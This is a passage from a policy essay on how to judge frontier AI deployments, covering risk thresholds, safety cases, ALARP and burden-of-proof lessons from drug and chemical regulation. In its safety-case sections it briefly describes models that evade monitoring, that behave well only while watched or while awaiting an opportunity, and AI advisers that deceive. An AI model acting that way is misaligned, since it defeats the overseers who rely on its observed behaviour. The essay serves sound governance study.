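The critics' point about the infinity and Weitzman's point about the limit are both correct. An auditor can act on both by reporting the total expected loss and the share of it that comes from outcomes larger than any on record. If most of the expected loss comes from those outcomes, the total depends mainly on assumptions about the tail, and comparing it precisely with $10 billion of benefits is misleading. The FRONTIER Act excludes part of the tail by counting only risks that are foreseeable and material, but it doesn't define "material" or cap the magnitude, so two verifiers could choose very different cut-offs and both comply.

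### Limits that benefits cannot buy off

The total of many small benefits grows with the number of users, so an auditor who adds all benefits and harms into a single sum could approve a deployment that almost nobody would accept. The Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, which puts the cost of an accident that kills 50 people at $710 million. A model worth $10 billion a year could cause 14 such accidents every year and still have a net benefit.

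A risk threshold prevents this by setting a limit that no amount of benefit can justify exceeding. In 2001, Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed one for accidents of almost exactly this size. It regards a chance higher than one in 5,000 a year of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable. In Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set their own thresholds for severe risks, as Raman and colleagues recount.

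The next table applies three methods to three imaginary models, each of which could cause the $1 trillion catastrophe. The threshold is a 0.1% chance a year.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit beyond what rivals supply | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Expected yearly loss | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
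| Decision by a single sum | Release | Release | Refuse |
| Decision by the threshold alone | Refuse | Release | Release |
| Decision by the threshold, then a sum | Refuse | Release | Refuse |

Model C would pass a test based only on a risk threshold, because its risk is small, even though it offers almost no benefit. Comparing its expected benefits with its expected losses afterwards would rule it out. The same comparison can also show whether Model B's developer should reduce the risk further. If another safeguard would halve the remaining risk for $50 million, it would cut expected losses by $250 million, and the developer should install it even though the model is already under the threshold.

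Economists argue, with good reason, that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that a model just above it may be worth far more than one just below. Refusing to deploy a model can also make a catastrophe more likely, as in the earlier example of a model that speeds up work on a vaccine. The threshold should therefore apply to the net change in the chance of catastrophe, so that preventing one disaster can offset the risk of another, but small benefits such as faster emails can't.

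A threshold removes the argument about benefits, which developers can most easily inflate, but an auditor still has to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare or novel disasters may give only a very broad range instead of a clear line. Experts whose estimates range from 0.01% to 5% will disagree about whether a model meets a 0.1% limit. Raman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety. If estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten, an auditor who wants to keep the true risk below 0.1% should refuse any model with an estimated risk above 0.01%.

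Many companies limit a model's capabilities rather than its risk, for example by capping how much it can help someone make a biological weapon. Testers can measure capabilities much more reliably than risk. But the same capability is more dangerous if the weights are public than if the developer can watch every user, so a capability limit alone can be too strict for one release and too lax for another.

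The limit should also be lower for larger catastrophes, as it is on a frequency-severity curve. If we start from the HSE figure of one in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths and reduce the limit in proportion to the number killed, the limit for an accident that kills 5,000 people is one in 500,000 a year. On a steeper curve, where the limit falls with the square of the number killed, it is one in 50 million. Choosing between these curves means deciding whether one accident that kills 5,000 people is as bad as a hundred that kill 50 each, or much worse. That is a moral choice, and a legislature has a better claim to make it than a verifier paid by the developer.

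Unlike a single total, the curve also shows the estimate for each size of accident separately, so readers can see where the evidence stops. For frontier models, the best of these methods seems to be applying a threshold in the form of a curve, then summing the benefits and harms of models that pass. This counts large benefits without letting them offset a disaster. For diagnostic software or self-driving cars, where harms occur one at a time and people have counted them, the sum is usually enough.

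### When the people at risk are not the people who gain

The $1 trillion catastrophe is equivalent to about 70,000 deaths at $14.2 million each. If those deaths fell at random among the world's 8.2 billion people, the break-even risk of 1% a year would give each person about a one in 12 million chance of dying each year, equivalent to a loss of $1.20 at the same value per death. Each of the 100 million users gains $100 in exchange for that risk. The other 8.1 billion people, almost 99% of humanity, bear the same risk and gain nothing, so they are worse off even though total benefits equal total expected harm.

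Limits on individual risk don't help with this, because the HSE's limit for members of the public is one in 10,000 a year, and one in 12 million is far below it. But suppose all 70,000 deaths would occur in one city of a million people whose water system depends on vulnerable software. The total is the same, but each resident has a one-in-1,400 chance of dying each year, which is seven times the limit. An auditor should therefore check both the size of the accident and the risk to whoever is most exposed.

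Some philosophers think that no number of small benefits can justify a grave harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free the technician only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon argues that they should do so no matter how many people are watching.

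We constantly expose one another to tiny risks of death for convenience, for example by driving to a restaurant. Most people accept this, and a rule against it would forbid ordinary life. But drivers mostly run the same risks that they impose, and they share in the benefits of a society with cars. Someone who has never used an AI model is exposed to its risks without imposing similar risks on others or sharing in the benefits as a user does.

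Waymo's record suggests how a developer could answer the complaint that its product puts people who don't use it at risk. In the company's study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common than with human drivers, so people outside the car benefited too. An AI developer who could show a similar benefit to people who don't use its model, perhaps because the model also improves defences against cyberattacks, would have a much stronger case than one who could show only a large total benefit.

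Otherwise, the developer could compensate the non-users. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the 8.1 billion non-users together bear about $1 billion of expected harm, which a levy on a $10 billion product could cover. At 1%, the levy would take nearly all of the benefit. A promise to pay after a catastrophe is much less convincing, because no company could pay $1 trillion and the people who died could not be compensated.

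Raman and colleagues want a wide range of interested groups to help set the thresholds, which would at least give non-users a voice. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't specify who must receive a model's benefits, so an IVO could weigh the developer's profits against the risk to that city.

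## How a safety case puts the argument in the developer's hands

An auditor can't weigh a possible catastrophe against a model's benefits without some account of why the developer's precautions should work. In a safety case, the developer has to write that account for one system in one stated use, and a reviewer looks for flaws in it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer therefore carries both the burden of production and the burden of proof.

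### A small case and its reviewer

Suppose a company wants to supply a hospital with an AI assistant that drafts letters telling patients how to take their medication at home. A pharmacist reads each draft before the patient gets it. The company's top claim is that, on the adult wards over the next year, at most one letter in 100,000 will go out with a serious dosing error.

The top claim rests on two sub-claims, that the assistant makes a serious error in at most one draft in 1,000 and that pharmacists catch at least 99% of those errors. As evidence, the company offers a test on 3,000 past cases, in which the assistant made no serious errors, and a trial in which pharmacists caught all 300 planted errors. By the rule of three, each result is just enough to support its sub-claim at 95% confidence. The company also assumes that future patients will resemble past ones and that nobody will change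 the model.

Engineers call a reason the argument might fail a defeater. A reviewer might find these:

| Part of the case | Reviewer's objection | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in 3,000 past cases | The hospital has since started using two new drugs | Test recent cases, or exclude those drugs |
| Pharmacists caught all 300 planted errors | They knew they were in a trial, but on the wards they may read 1,000 clean drafts before a bad one | Plant errors in ordinary work without warning |
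| The two rates can be multiplied | The assistant's own errors may look more plausible than planted ones | Plant errors that earlier versions made |
| Nobody will change the model | The supplier updates it every few months | Freeze the version, or redo the case after each update |

If pharmacists catch only 90% of errors in ordinary work, one letter in 10,000 could contain a serious error, which is ten times the limit. The reviewer has no evidence that the true figure is 90%, but doesn't need any, because the company claimed 99% and its trial doesn't show that rate for ordinary work. The company has to run a better trial or make a weaker claim.

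The top claim of a safety case has to be about the outcome, so a list of tests the company ran would not be a safety case. Buhl and colleagues apply the same rule to the safety frameworks frontier developers publish. A developer that shows it followed its framework still has to explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Safety cases developed in British industry. Regulators had mostly enforced design rules, but a series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s suggested that companies could follow the rules without thinking hard about their own plants. Nuclear operators were already writing safety cases when Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. After a public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, Britain required safety cases offshore too.

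A British safety case usually has to show that risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a civil claim over a miner's death, which the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr summarises in *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017). The mine owner had to keep the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal told owners to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. An owner who did less than was possible could win only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two.

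A safeguard can therefore cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory. Suppose having a second pharmacist check the riskiest prescriptions would cost £200,000 a year and prevent harm worth £120,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the check, but the Edwards test would probably require it, because a cost of less than twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* offers no formula, but it allows the cost to exceed the benefit by more when the initial risk is larger. HSE settles most cases by comparing a company's precautions with established good practice, which hardly exists yet for frontier AI.

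Parliament put a similar burden into criminal law with Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. An employer accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The employer need only show that this is more likely than not, but a jury can convict even if it has a reasonable doubt on that point. The prosecution must first make its own case, but according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defence of reasonable practicability*, it only has to prove that the state of affairs at work created a risk of injury.

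The Court of Appeal considered whether this burden was fair in a 2002 case that the law firm CMS describes in *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*. A jury had convicted David Davies after a reversing digger crushed a subcontractor to death at the plant-hire firm he ran, and he was fined £15,000. The judges upheld the burden partly because Davies had chosen to run a regulated business, because a defendant may be "the only person who really knows" what precautions he took, and because Davies didn't face prison. The last reason is weaker now because Parliament made prison possible for many of these offences in 2008, as part of the changes that Elliott and Appleby discuss in *Legislation and proportionality*.

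Some British critics think the gross-disproportion test makes companies too cautious. In *Baker v Quantum*, a Supreme Court judge called it "an unjustified gloss" on the law, and Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* cites the case to argue for plain proportionality. In March 2026 the UK government complained that nuclear regulators aim to keep the public's radiation dose from a site to 0.02 millisieverts, although the average person receives 2.6 a year from all sources. It blamed this target for expensive upgrades with no health benefit, and planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in nuclear legislation by the end of the year.

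### Where the benefits go

In the ALARP test, "benefit" means the harm that an extra safeguard would prevent. A safety case can leave out what the product does for its users entirely, so an assistant that nobody found useful could pass. Suppose, on the other hand, that doctors who write the hospital's letters themselves make a serious error in one letter in 5,000. An assistant with an error rate of one in 10,000 would halve the number of serious errors and still fail its own safety case.

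A product's usefulness can affect a safety case indirectly. Whoever sets the risk limit may choose a looser one for a valuable product, and a developer may argue that a safeguard would ruin the product and is therefore too great a sacrifice. But even a good safety case covers only the risk, so the decision-maker still has to compare the remaining risk with the benefits. To do that, the hospital needs to know how many errors its doctors make now.

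### Three proposals for AI

Outside evaluators often look for dangerous abilities in a model, and the developer releases it if they find none. This leaves the burden of proof on the evaluators, since the model counts as safe if they run out of time or look in the wrong place. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose reversing this burden in *Affirmative safety*. Regulators would set a limit for each category of risk, and the developer would have to show that the risks from its activities stay below those limits. The evidence could come from the model's behaviour, its internal workings or how the developer trained it.

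Wasil and colleagues suggest illustrative risk limits of one in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of control, and one in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. They don't say what time period the limits cover. A real rule would need to, because a risk of one in 100,000 a day adds up to about one in 270 a year.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) focuses on how a developer could meet such a limit. The developer first defines the whole system, including its filters and human reviewers, then lists the outcomes it must prevent and justifies its assumptions about the deployment setting. Next, it divides the system into parts and assesses whether any part could cause a catastrophe alone, then whether several could do so together. The paper sorts the arguments a developer could use into four types.

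| Type of argument | What the developer has to show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | Attackers find a method that the testers missed |
| Control | Monitoring and other restrictions would prevent a catastrophe | A user or the model evades them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | It behaves well only while it waits for an opportunity |
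| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model safe | The adviser is mistaken or deceptive |

For an inability argument, testers list the ways someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe. They design easier tasks that anyone carrying out those plans would have to be able to do, and train the model specifically on those tasks. If the model still fails, it probably can't carry out the plans. This is fairly strong evidence, but the argument works only for weak models. OpenAI, for example, can hardly argue that its Astra model is unable to help with serious hacking after rating that ability "Critical". Developers of more capable models have to rely on the other three types of argument, which are harder to check.

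Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone can use with a free account. They set the risk limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model and for some further training, and the developer has to write a new case once either allowance runs out.

These limits require very different amounts of evidence. In the earlier example, 20 groups a year try to misuse a model, and each has a one-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe if it gets past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible limit for a deployment. If that deployment lasts a year, the developer would need 600 test campaigns without a safeguard failure. A yearly limit of one in 100,000 would take 60,000 such campaigns, and the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch would take six million.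 Nobody will run six million campaigns, so a developer could meet that limit only with strong arguments that the model lacks the ability to help cause a catastrophe or that very few people would try to misuse it.

### Putting a number on confidence

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and combine the probabilities. Suppose the top claim needs ten sub-claims to be true, and each is 95% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%. If they tend to fail together, it could be as high as 95%, and if no two ever fail together, it is only 50%. Usually, nobody has measured how the failures are related.

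Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a safety case, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation avoids a formula and, in *Safety cases*, its 2026 guide for inspectors, asks for "appropriate confidence" in each claim. It treats expert judgement that nobody has rigorously challenged as a sign of a poor case.

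The probabilities are still useful for finding the weakest claim, where more testing would help most, but they are much less useful as a final score because they leave out any danger the developer didn't think of.

### When the writers already believe the conclusion

An RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined its safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The case had taken nearly four years and over £400,000 to produce, but it missed the key dangers. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An AI developer who points to a long record of harmless use could easily make the same mistake.

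The aircraft's operators might have corrected some of the errors, but the operators at its base, RAF Kinloss, didn't know the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at the contractor BAE Systems, gave full access to it. Haddon-Cave also criticised auditors for checking how companies wrote safety cases instead of checking the contents. In *Zen and safety cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would start by looking for danger.

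The software-safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks confirmation bias is built into the safety-case method. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and someone who has to write such an argument will tend to look for evidence that supports it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that this bias may be impossible to avoid. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, reject some objections to the method but find this one credible.

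Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British offshore regime, replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that a strong regulator corrects the bias by challenging the case. He regards the Nimrod safety case as a badly flawed example of the method. But in a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson doubted that American regulators could find enough people able to evaluate whatever argument a company might make. That seems a serious difficulty for AI, because developers can pay such people far more than a government can.

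Leveson prefers to make companies follow a specified process, so that they can't choose which evidence a regulator sees. Wilkinson objects that fixed rules suit a fleet of similar submarines better than oil platforms that all differ. AI models also change faster than most governments can write rules. But regulators can combine fixed rules with safety cases, as Lord Cullen recommended for oil platforms. An AI regulator could require developers to run a fixed set of tests and disclose every result, then let them build the rest of the argument.

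Clymer and colleagues propose another remedy, in which a second team writes a case that the system is dangerous and the reviewer reads both cases. This would work only if the second team had the same access to the model as the first and gained nothing from its release.

It is hard to say how well safety cases work overall. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, by Habli and colleagues, found almost no research that tests the claims made for them. Major accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases prevent them. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review in which companies reported that they had got better at identifying hazards, in some instances because they had never examined their operations so systematically before. These reports are encouraging, but they are based on the companies' own impressions.

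Complaints about paperwork have continued. The UK government's March 2026 plan called nuclear safety cases "excessively detailed" and criticised companies for having consultants write them to satisfy regulators. Three months later, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced that a single guide would replace two older ones, in the hope that operators would use their safety cases to run their plants.

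### Whether an impossible demand is a ban

A safety case has to show only that the risk is below a limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects some accidents even where a company has reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable. Some people object that making developers prove safety would amount to banning AI development, because nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. This is a good objection to demanding certainty, but some developers could show that their risk is below a limit. The hospital's supplier could do so with a better trial, and the developer of a weak general-purpose model could argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm.

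The objection is stronger for the most capable models. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 kinds of argument on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful AI. None got full marks on all three. A strict rule might therefore keep such models off the market for years.

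If a wrongful approval could be catastrophic and nobody can show that the risk is tolerable, refusing the model is reasonable. Unlike the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, this refusal would end when someone produced good enough evidence. But if a legislature sets a risk limit so low that no feasible evidence could show a system meets it, it has banned the system and should defend the limit as a ban.

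A softer rule would only require developers to search seriously for dangers and report what they found. Any competent developer could comply. However, this rule would impose only a burden of production, not a burden of proof, so it would allow the release of a dangerous model if testers had failed to find the danger.

### What a less expert reviewer can reject

The reviewer raised all four objections to the hospital's case by reading the evidence carefully and knowing how hospitals work, without needing to understand neural networks. A reviewer of a frontier developer's case can similarly notice that the developer tested an earlier version of its model, relied on a safeguard that some customers won't have, or drew a conclusion that depends on an unsupported claim.

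A reviewer can also reject a case for being impossible to follow. ONR's guide treats language that users can't understand as a symptom of a deficient case. If the developer carries the burden of proof, the reviewer's confusion should count against the developer. This matters more now that a company can have its own models write thousands of pages overnight. The guide already asks nuclear operators to be open about where they used AI to draft a safety case.

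Omissions are much harder to catch. If the hospital's supplier ran its trial at three hospitals and reported only the best result, reviewers couldn't tell from the document. The judges in the Davies case treated the defendant's superior knowledge as a reason to make the defendant prove the point, but such knowledge also helps a developer write a safety case that outsiders can't fault. Reviewers therefore need the right to see every test result, question the staff who ran the tests and choose some tests themselves.

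One of Wasil and colleagues' proposals would reverse the developer's information advantage on a single question. A tester would give the developer 100 models, an unknown number of which had learned to behave well only when they thought someone was watching. The developer would have to identify those models from their internal workings, using cases where all 100 behaved identically. The tester would know the answers, so a reviewer could score the results without understanding the developer's methods. A perfect score would still show only that the developer could detect the kinds of deception the tester knew how to train into a model.

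## What happened in other industries when the burden moved

American drug regulators have long had the access that a reviewer of safety cases needs. They can inspect a company's records, refuse a drug that was inadequately tested, and withdraw it if the application contained a false statement. Regulators of dietary supplements and industrial chemicals have had much weaker powers, sometimes over the same substances. Comparing these systems is a rough test of how the burden of proof matters, since products such as cancer drugs and vitamin pills also differ in ways unrelated to the law.

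| Regime | Default | Who pays for the evidence | Who must convince, and how far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs since 1962 | Off the market | Manufacturer | Manufacturer must show that the drug is safe and, by "substantial evidence", that it works |
| US dietary supplements since 1994 | On the market | Mostly the government | Government must prove in court that a product is adulterated |
| US industrial chemicals, 1976–2016 | On the market | Mostly the government, unless it first justified a testing rule | Government must show an unreasonable risk by "substantial evidence", and that no lighter measure would do |
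| US industrial chemicals since 2016 | Existing chemicals stay on the market; new ones wait for a government finding | Companies, if the government orders tests | Government must show an unreasonable risk by "substantial evidence" |
| EU chemicals since 2007 | Off the market until registered | Companies | Companies must supply data; authorities must usually show an unacceptable risk before restricting a substance |

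### Drugs and supplements

Under a 1938 law, a drug company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but its application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked for more data on the sedative thalidomide. Her requests kept the drug off the American market while it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies elsewhere.

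The scandal helped pass the U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which made FDA's explicit approval a condition of sale. FDA must refuse a drug if the agency has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, or if there is no "substantial evidence" that it does what the label claims. The law defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. According to FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, such studies are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, placebo effects and biased observation.

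The new rule also applied to drugs already on sale. FDA withdrew its approvals for one company's citrus bioflavonoid products because the company submitted no well-controlled studies, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in 1973. FDA didn't have to show that the products were ineffective.

Companies now sell citrus bioflavonoids as dietary supplements without such studies. The U.S. Congress's *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* puts the burden of proof "on each element" on the government when it claims that a supplement is adulterated, for instance because it poses an unreasonable risk of illness. The court considers the matter afresh and doesn't have to defer to FDA's conclusions. Seventy-five days before selling a supplement with an ingredient new to the market since 1994, a company generally has to send FDA its reasons for thinking the ingredient is safe, but it doesn't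 need approval. Sellers can't claim to cure a disease, and a label that describes how a product affects the body must state that FDA has not evaluated the claim.

*Regulation of Dietary Supplements* explains that, in practice, FDA generally acts only after something has gone wrong with a product on the market. FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant for weight loss, in 1997 but banned it only in 2004, after reports of about 150 deaths. One manufacturer, Metabolife, had assured FDA that it knew of no health problems among its customers, but in 2002 it handed over records of more than 14,000 complaints.

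FDA had banned ephedra after weighing its risks against its benefits. In 2005 a federal judge in Utah ruled that this wrongly put the burden on sellers to prove a benefit, but an appeals court restored the ban in 2006. In February 2006 the government was still suing to seize ephedrine products from a single company, according to *Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Crawford*.

Defenders of the 1994 law can point out that the government carries the same burden for ordinary food, an argument SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FD&C* attributes to the lawyer Peter Barton Hutt. The law also left people free to buy what they wanted. Traver (2023) reports that annual supplement sales grew from $4 billion in 1994 to $72 billion, though sales don't show that the products work.

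Supplements cause real but fairly modest harm. A 2015 study led by Andrew Geller attributed about 23,000 American emergency-room visits a year to them, while an earlier study estimated about 700,000 for medicines. This difference doesn't show that the supplement rules are better, because medicines are far more potent and many of the people who take them are already ill. But it does suggest that a lax default does less harm when most products are mild. Ephedra was not mild, and the law provided no quick way to treat it differently.

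### Delayed drugs and harmful approvals

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 law. American companies introduced about 41 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated that consumers' net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug spending.

Other things could have caused the decline, such as a shortage of promising compounds, so Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which didn't require proof of effectiveness until later. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the American rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, which is a smaller effect than Peltzman's.

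Peltzman also thought the law had done little to keep out ineffective drugs, but the evidence is against him. When the FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed about 3,400 products that reached the market before 1962, they found more than 1,000 lacked good evidence of effectiveness. Patients had been paying for those drugs, and some had presumably taken them instead of something better.

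Some of the delay came from understaffing at FDA. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. Reviews became much faster, though the burden of proof didn't change. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. But the fees came with deadlines, which seem to have done some harm. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs FDA approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal.

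Dangerous drugs also reach the market when the manufacturer carries the burden of proof. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial by its maker, Merck, found in 2000 that patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart, and kept selling Vioxx until 2004. An FDA scientist and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck had met its burden before approval, but once Vioxx was on sale, doubt about the drug's risks made it easier for the company to keep selling it.

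So the drug rules prevented many wrongful approvals but also caused many wrongful refusals and delays. The calculations for pancreatic and prostate cancer suggest that whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends on the disease. But experience after 1992 shows that a government can cut the delay by paying for more reviewers, without moving the burden of proof.

### The burden on the American chemicals regulator

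The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate industrial chemicals. About 62,000 were already in use when EPA began its reviews, and they stayed on the market. Before EPA could make a company test one, it had to show that the existing data were inadequate. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed.

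*Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009), testimony from the congressional watchdog GAO, reported the results after three decades. EPA had required tests of about 200 chemicals and restricted five existing ones, out of more than 80,000 on its list. A testing rule took two to ten years to complete. Companies notified EPA of about 700 new chemicals a year, but 85% of the notices contained no health or safety test data, so EPA had to estimate the risks using data on chemicals with similar structures. Companies had little reason to volunteer test data, because a test could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take over a year.

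EPA's attempt to ban asbestos shows how heavy its burden of proof was. The agency started in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 ordered a phased ban on most products containing asbestos. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450–800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million a life.

A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later. Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, accepted that asbestos is dangerous but held that TSCA required EPA to use the "least burdensome" adequate measure. EPA had compared a total ban only with doing nothing more. The court said it should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and worked upwards, calculating the costs and benefits of each. Parts of the ban also looked very expensive. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would have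 saved about three lives at $43–76 million each. EPA had counted benefits only until 2000, although a young worker could fall ill decades later, and then cited the uncounted lives to justify the cost.

The court also objected that EPA had refused to assess the substitutes for asbestos, some of which were known carcinogens. Legal Planet's *What's Really Wrong With TSCA?* (2010) defends the ruling on this ground, and it is a good point. But the court was asking EPA to estimate the cost of every option for a long list of products, under a law that made it very hard to get the data from the companies that held it.

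EPA could have repaired its analysis and tried again, but it gave up. Rothschild (2024) finds that EPA never again tried to use the old law to ban a chemical. According to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*, mainly the ban on new uses of asbestos survived. Many other countries banned asbestos altogether. EPA later demanded more testing, but GAO's *Chemical Regulation* reported in 2013 that EPA had obtained testing of only 34 more chemicals since 2009.

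### What the 2016 reform changed

Congress rewrote the law in 2016, partly because of the asbestos case. EPA now has to review existing chemicals, can order tests without first writing a rule, and no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure. It must decide without considering costs whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable (Mealey's Pollution Liability Report, 2020). It must also make a finding on each new chemical before production starts.

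But EPA still carries the burden of proof for chemicals already in use, and it needs staff for its new duties. A GAO audit concluded that poor workforce planning contributed to the agency's missed deadlines (Bergeson & Campbell, *GAO Report Finds Workforce Planning Gaps Contributed to EPA's Missed TSCA Deadlines*, 2023). In 2024, EPA finally banned chrysotile, which Goldhaber's *Asbestos Tug of War* (2025) calls the last type of asbestos in American use.

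*Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes the first court test of the new kind of rule, which concerned methylene chloride, a solvent whose fumes have killed dozens of workers. EPA's 2024 rule banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and strictly controlled the rest, according to Steven Jones's *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (2026). In September 2026, the appeals court that had rejected the asbestos ban unanimously struck down this rule too.

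The judges found EPA's risk assessment unsupported by substantial evidence and threw out its finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) concludes that EPA can't play down contrary information in its files without a strong justification. That is a fair demand of any regulator, but the ruling also means that the solvent, which has a long record of deaths, may stay in use while EPA redoes its work. EPA's burden could soon get heavier. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate in August 2026 not to weaken the law.

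Drug companies and EPA must both provide "substantial evidence." EPA's version of the standard is undemanding on paper. Judge Smith described it as less than the weight of the evidence, or what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. Yet EPA has lost in court twice under this standard, over substances nobody considers harmless. The wording of a standard may matter less than who has to meet it and how easily they can get the evidence.

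### "No data, no market" in Europe

The European Union took the opposite approach in its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year can't sell it without registering it and providing data on its properties and hazards. By the last main deadline, in 2018, companies had registered 21,551 substances, about a hundred times EPA's 200. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because many chemicals on EPA's list are no longer in use and REACH requires little data for small quantities, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain.

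REACH has been less effective at restricting substances. For most substances, companies carry only the burden of production, and authorities that want a restriction must show an unacceptable risk. REACH reverses the burden of proof for substances on a special list. After a cut-off date, a company can use one of these only if it shows that it controls the risks adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. That list had 59 entries in 2022. The main list of restrictions has more than 70 entries, some covering large groups of chemicals, but many predate REACH.

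Much of the data was also poor. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened more than 1,800 files on high-volume substances and reported in 2015 that 58% failed at least one requirement. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency found important information missing for 211 of the 286 substances it checked (74%). The agency picks files that look suspicious, so its figure overstates the usual failure rate, but the German figure doesn't have this bias. Companies often argued, without good grounds, that results from a similar chemical made a test unnecessary.

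They could do this because the agency checked few files closely, and substances stayed on sale while it asked for the missing information. In practice, submitting a file was largely enough to keep a substance on the market, even if the file was incomplete. In 2020 the EU raised the share of files that the agency must check from 5% to 20%.

### Selective evidence, and what silence means

A developer usually knows its product best and can test it most cheaply, so it makes sense for the developer to supply the evidence. But the developer also chooses what to study and which results to report. Suppose a company runs 20 trials of a useless drug, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Anyone who sees only a successful trial will think the drug works.

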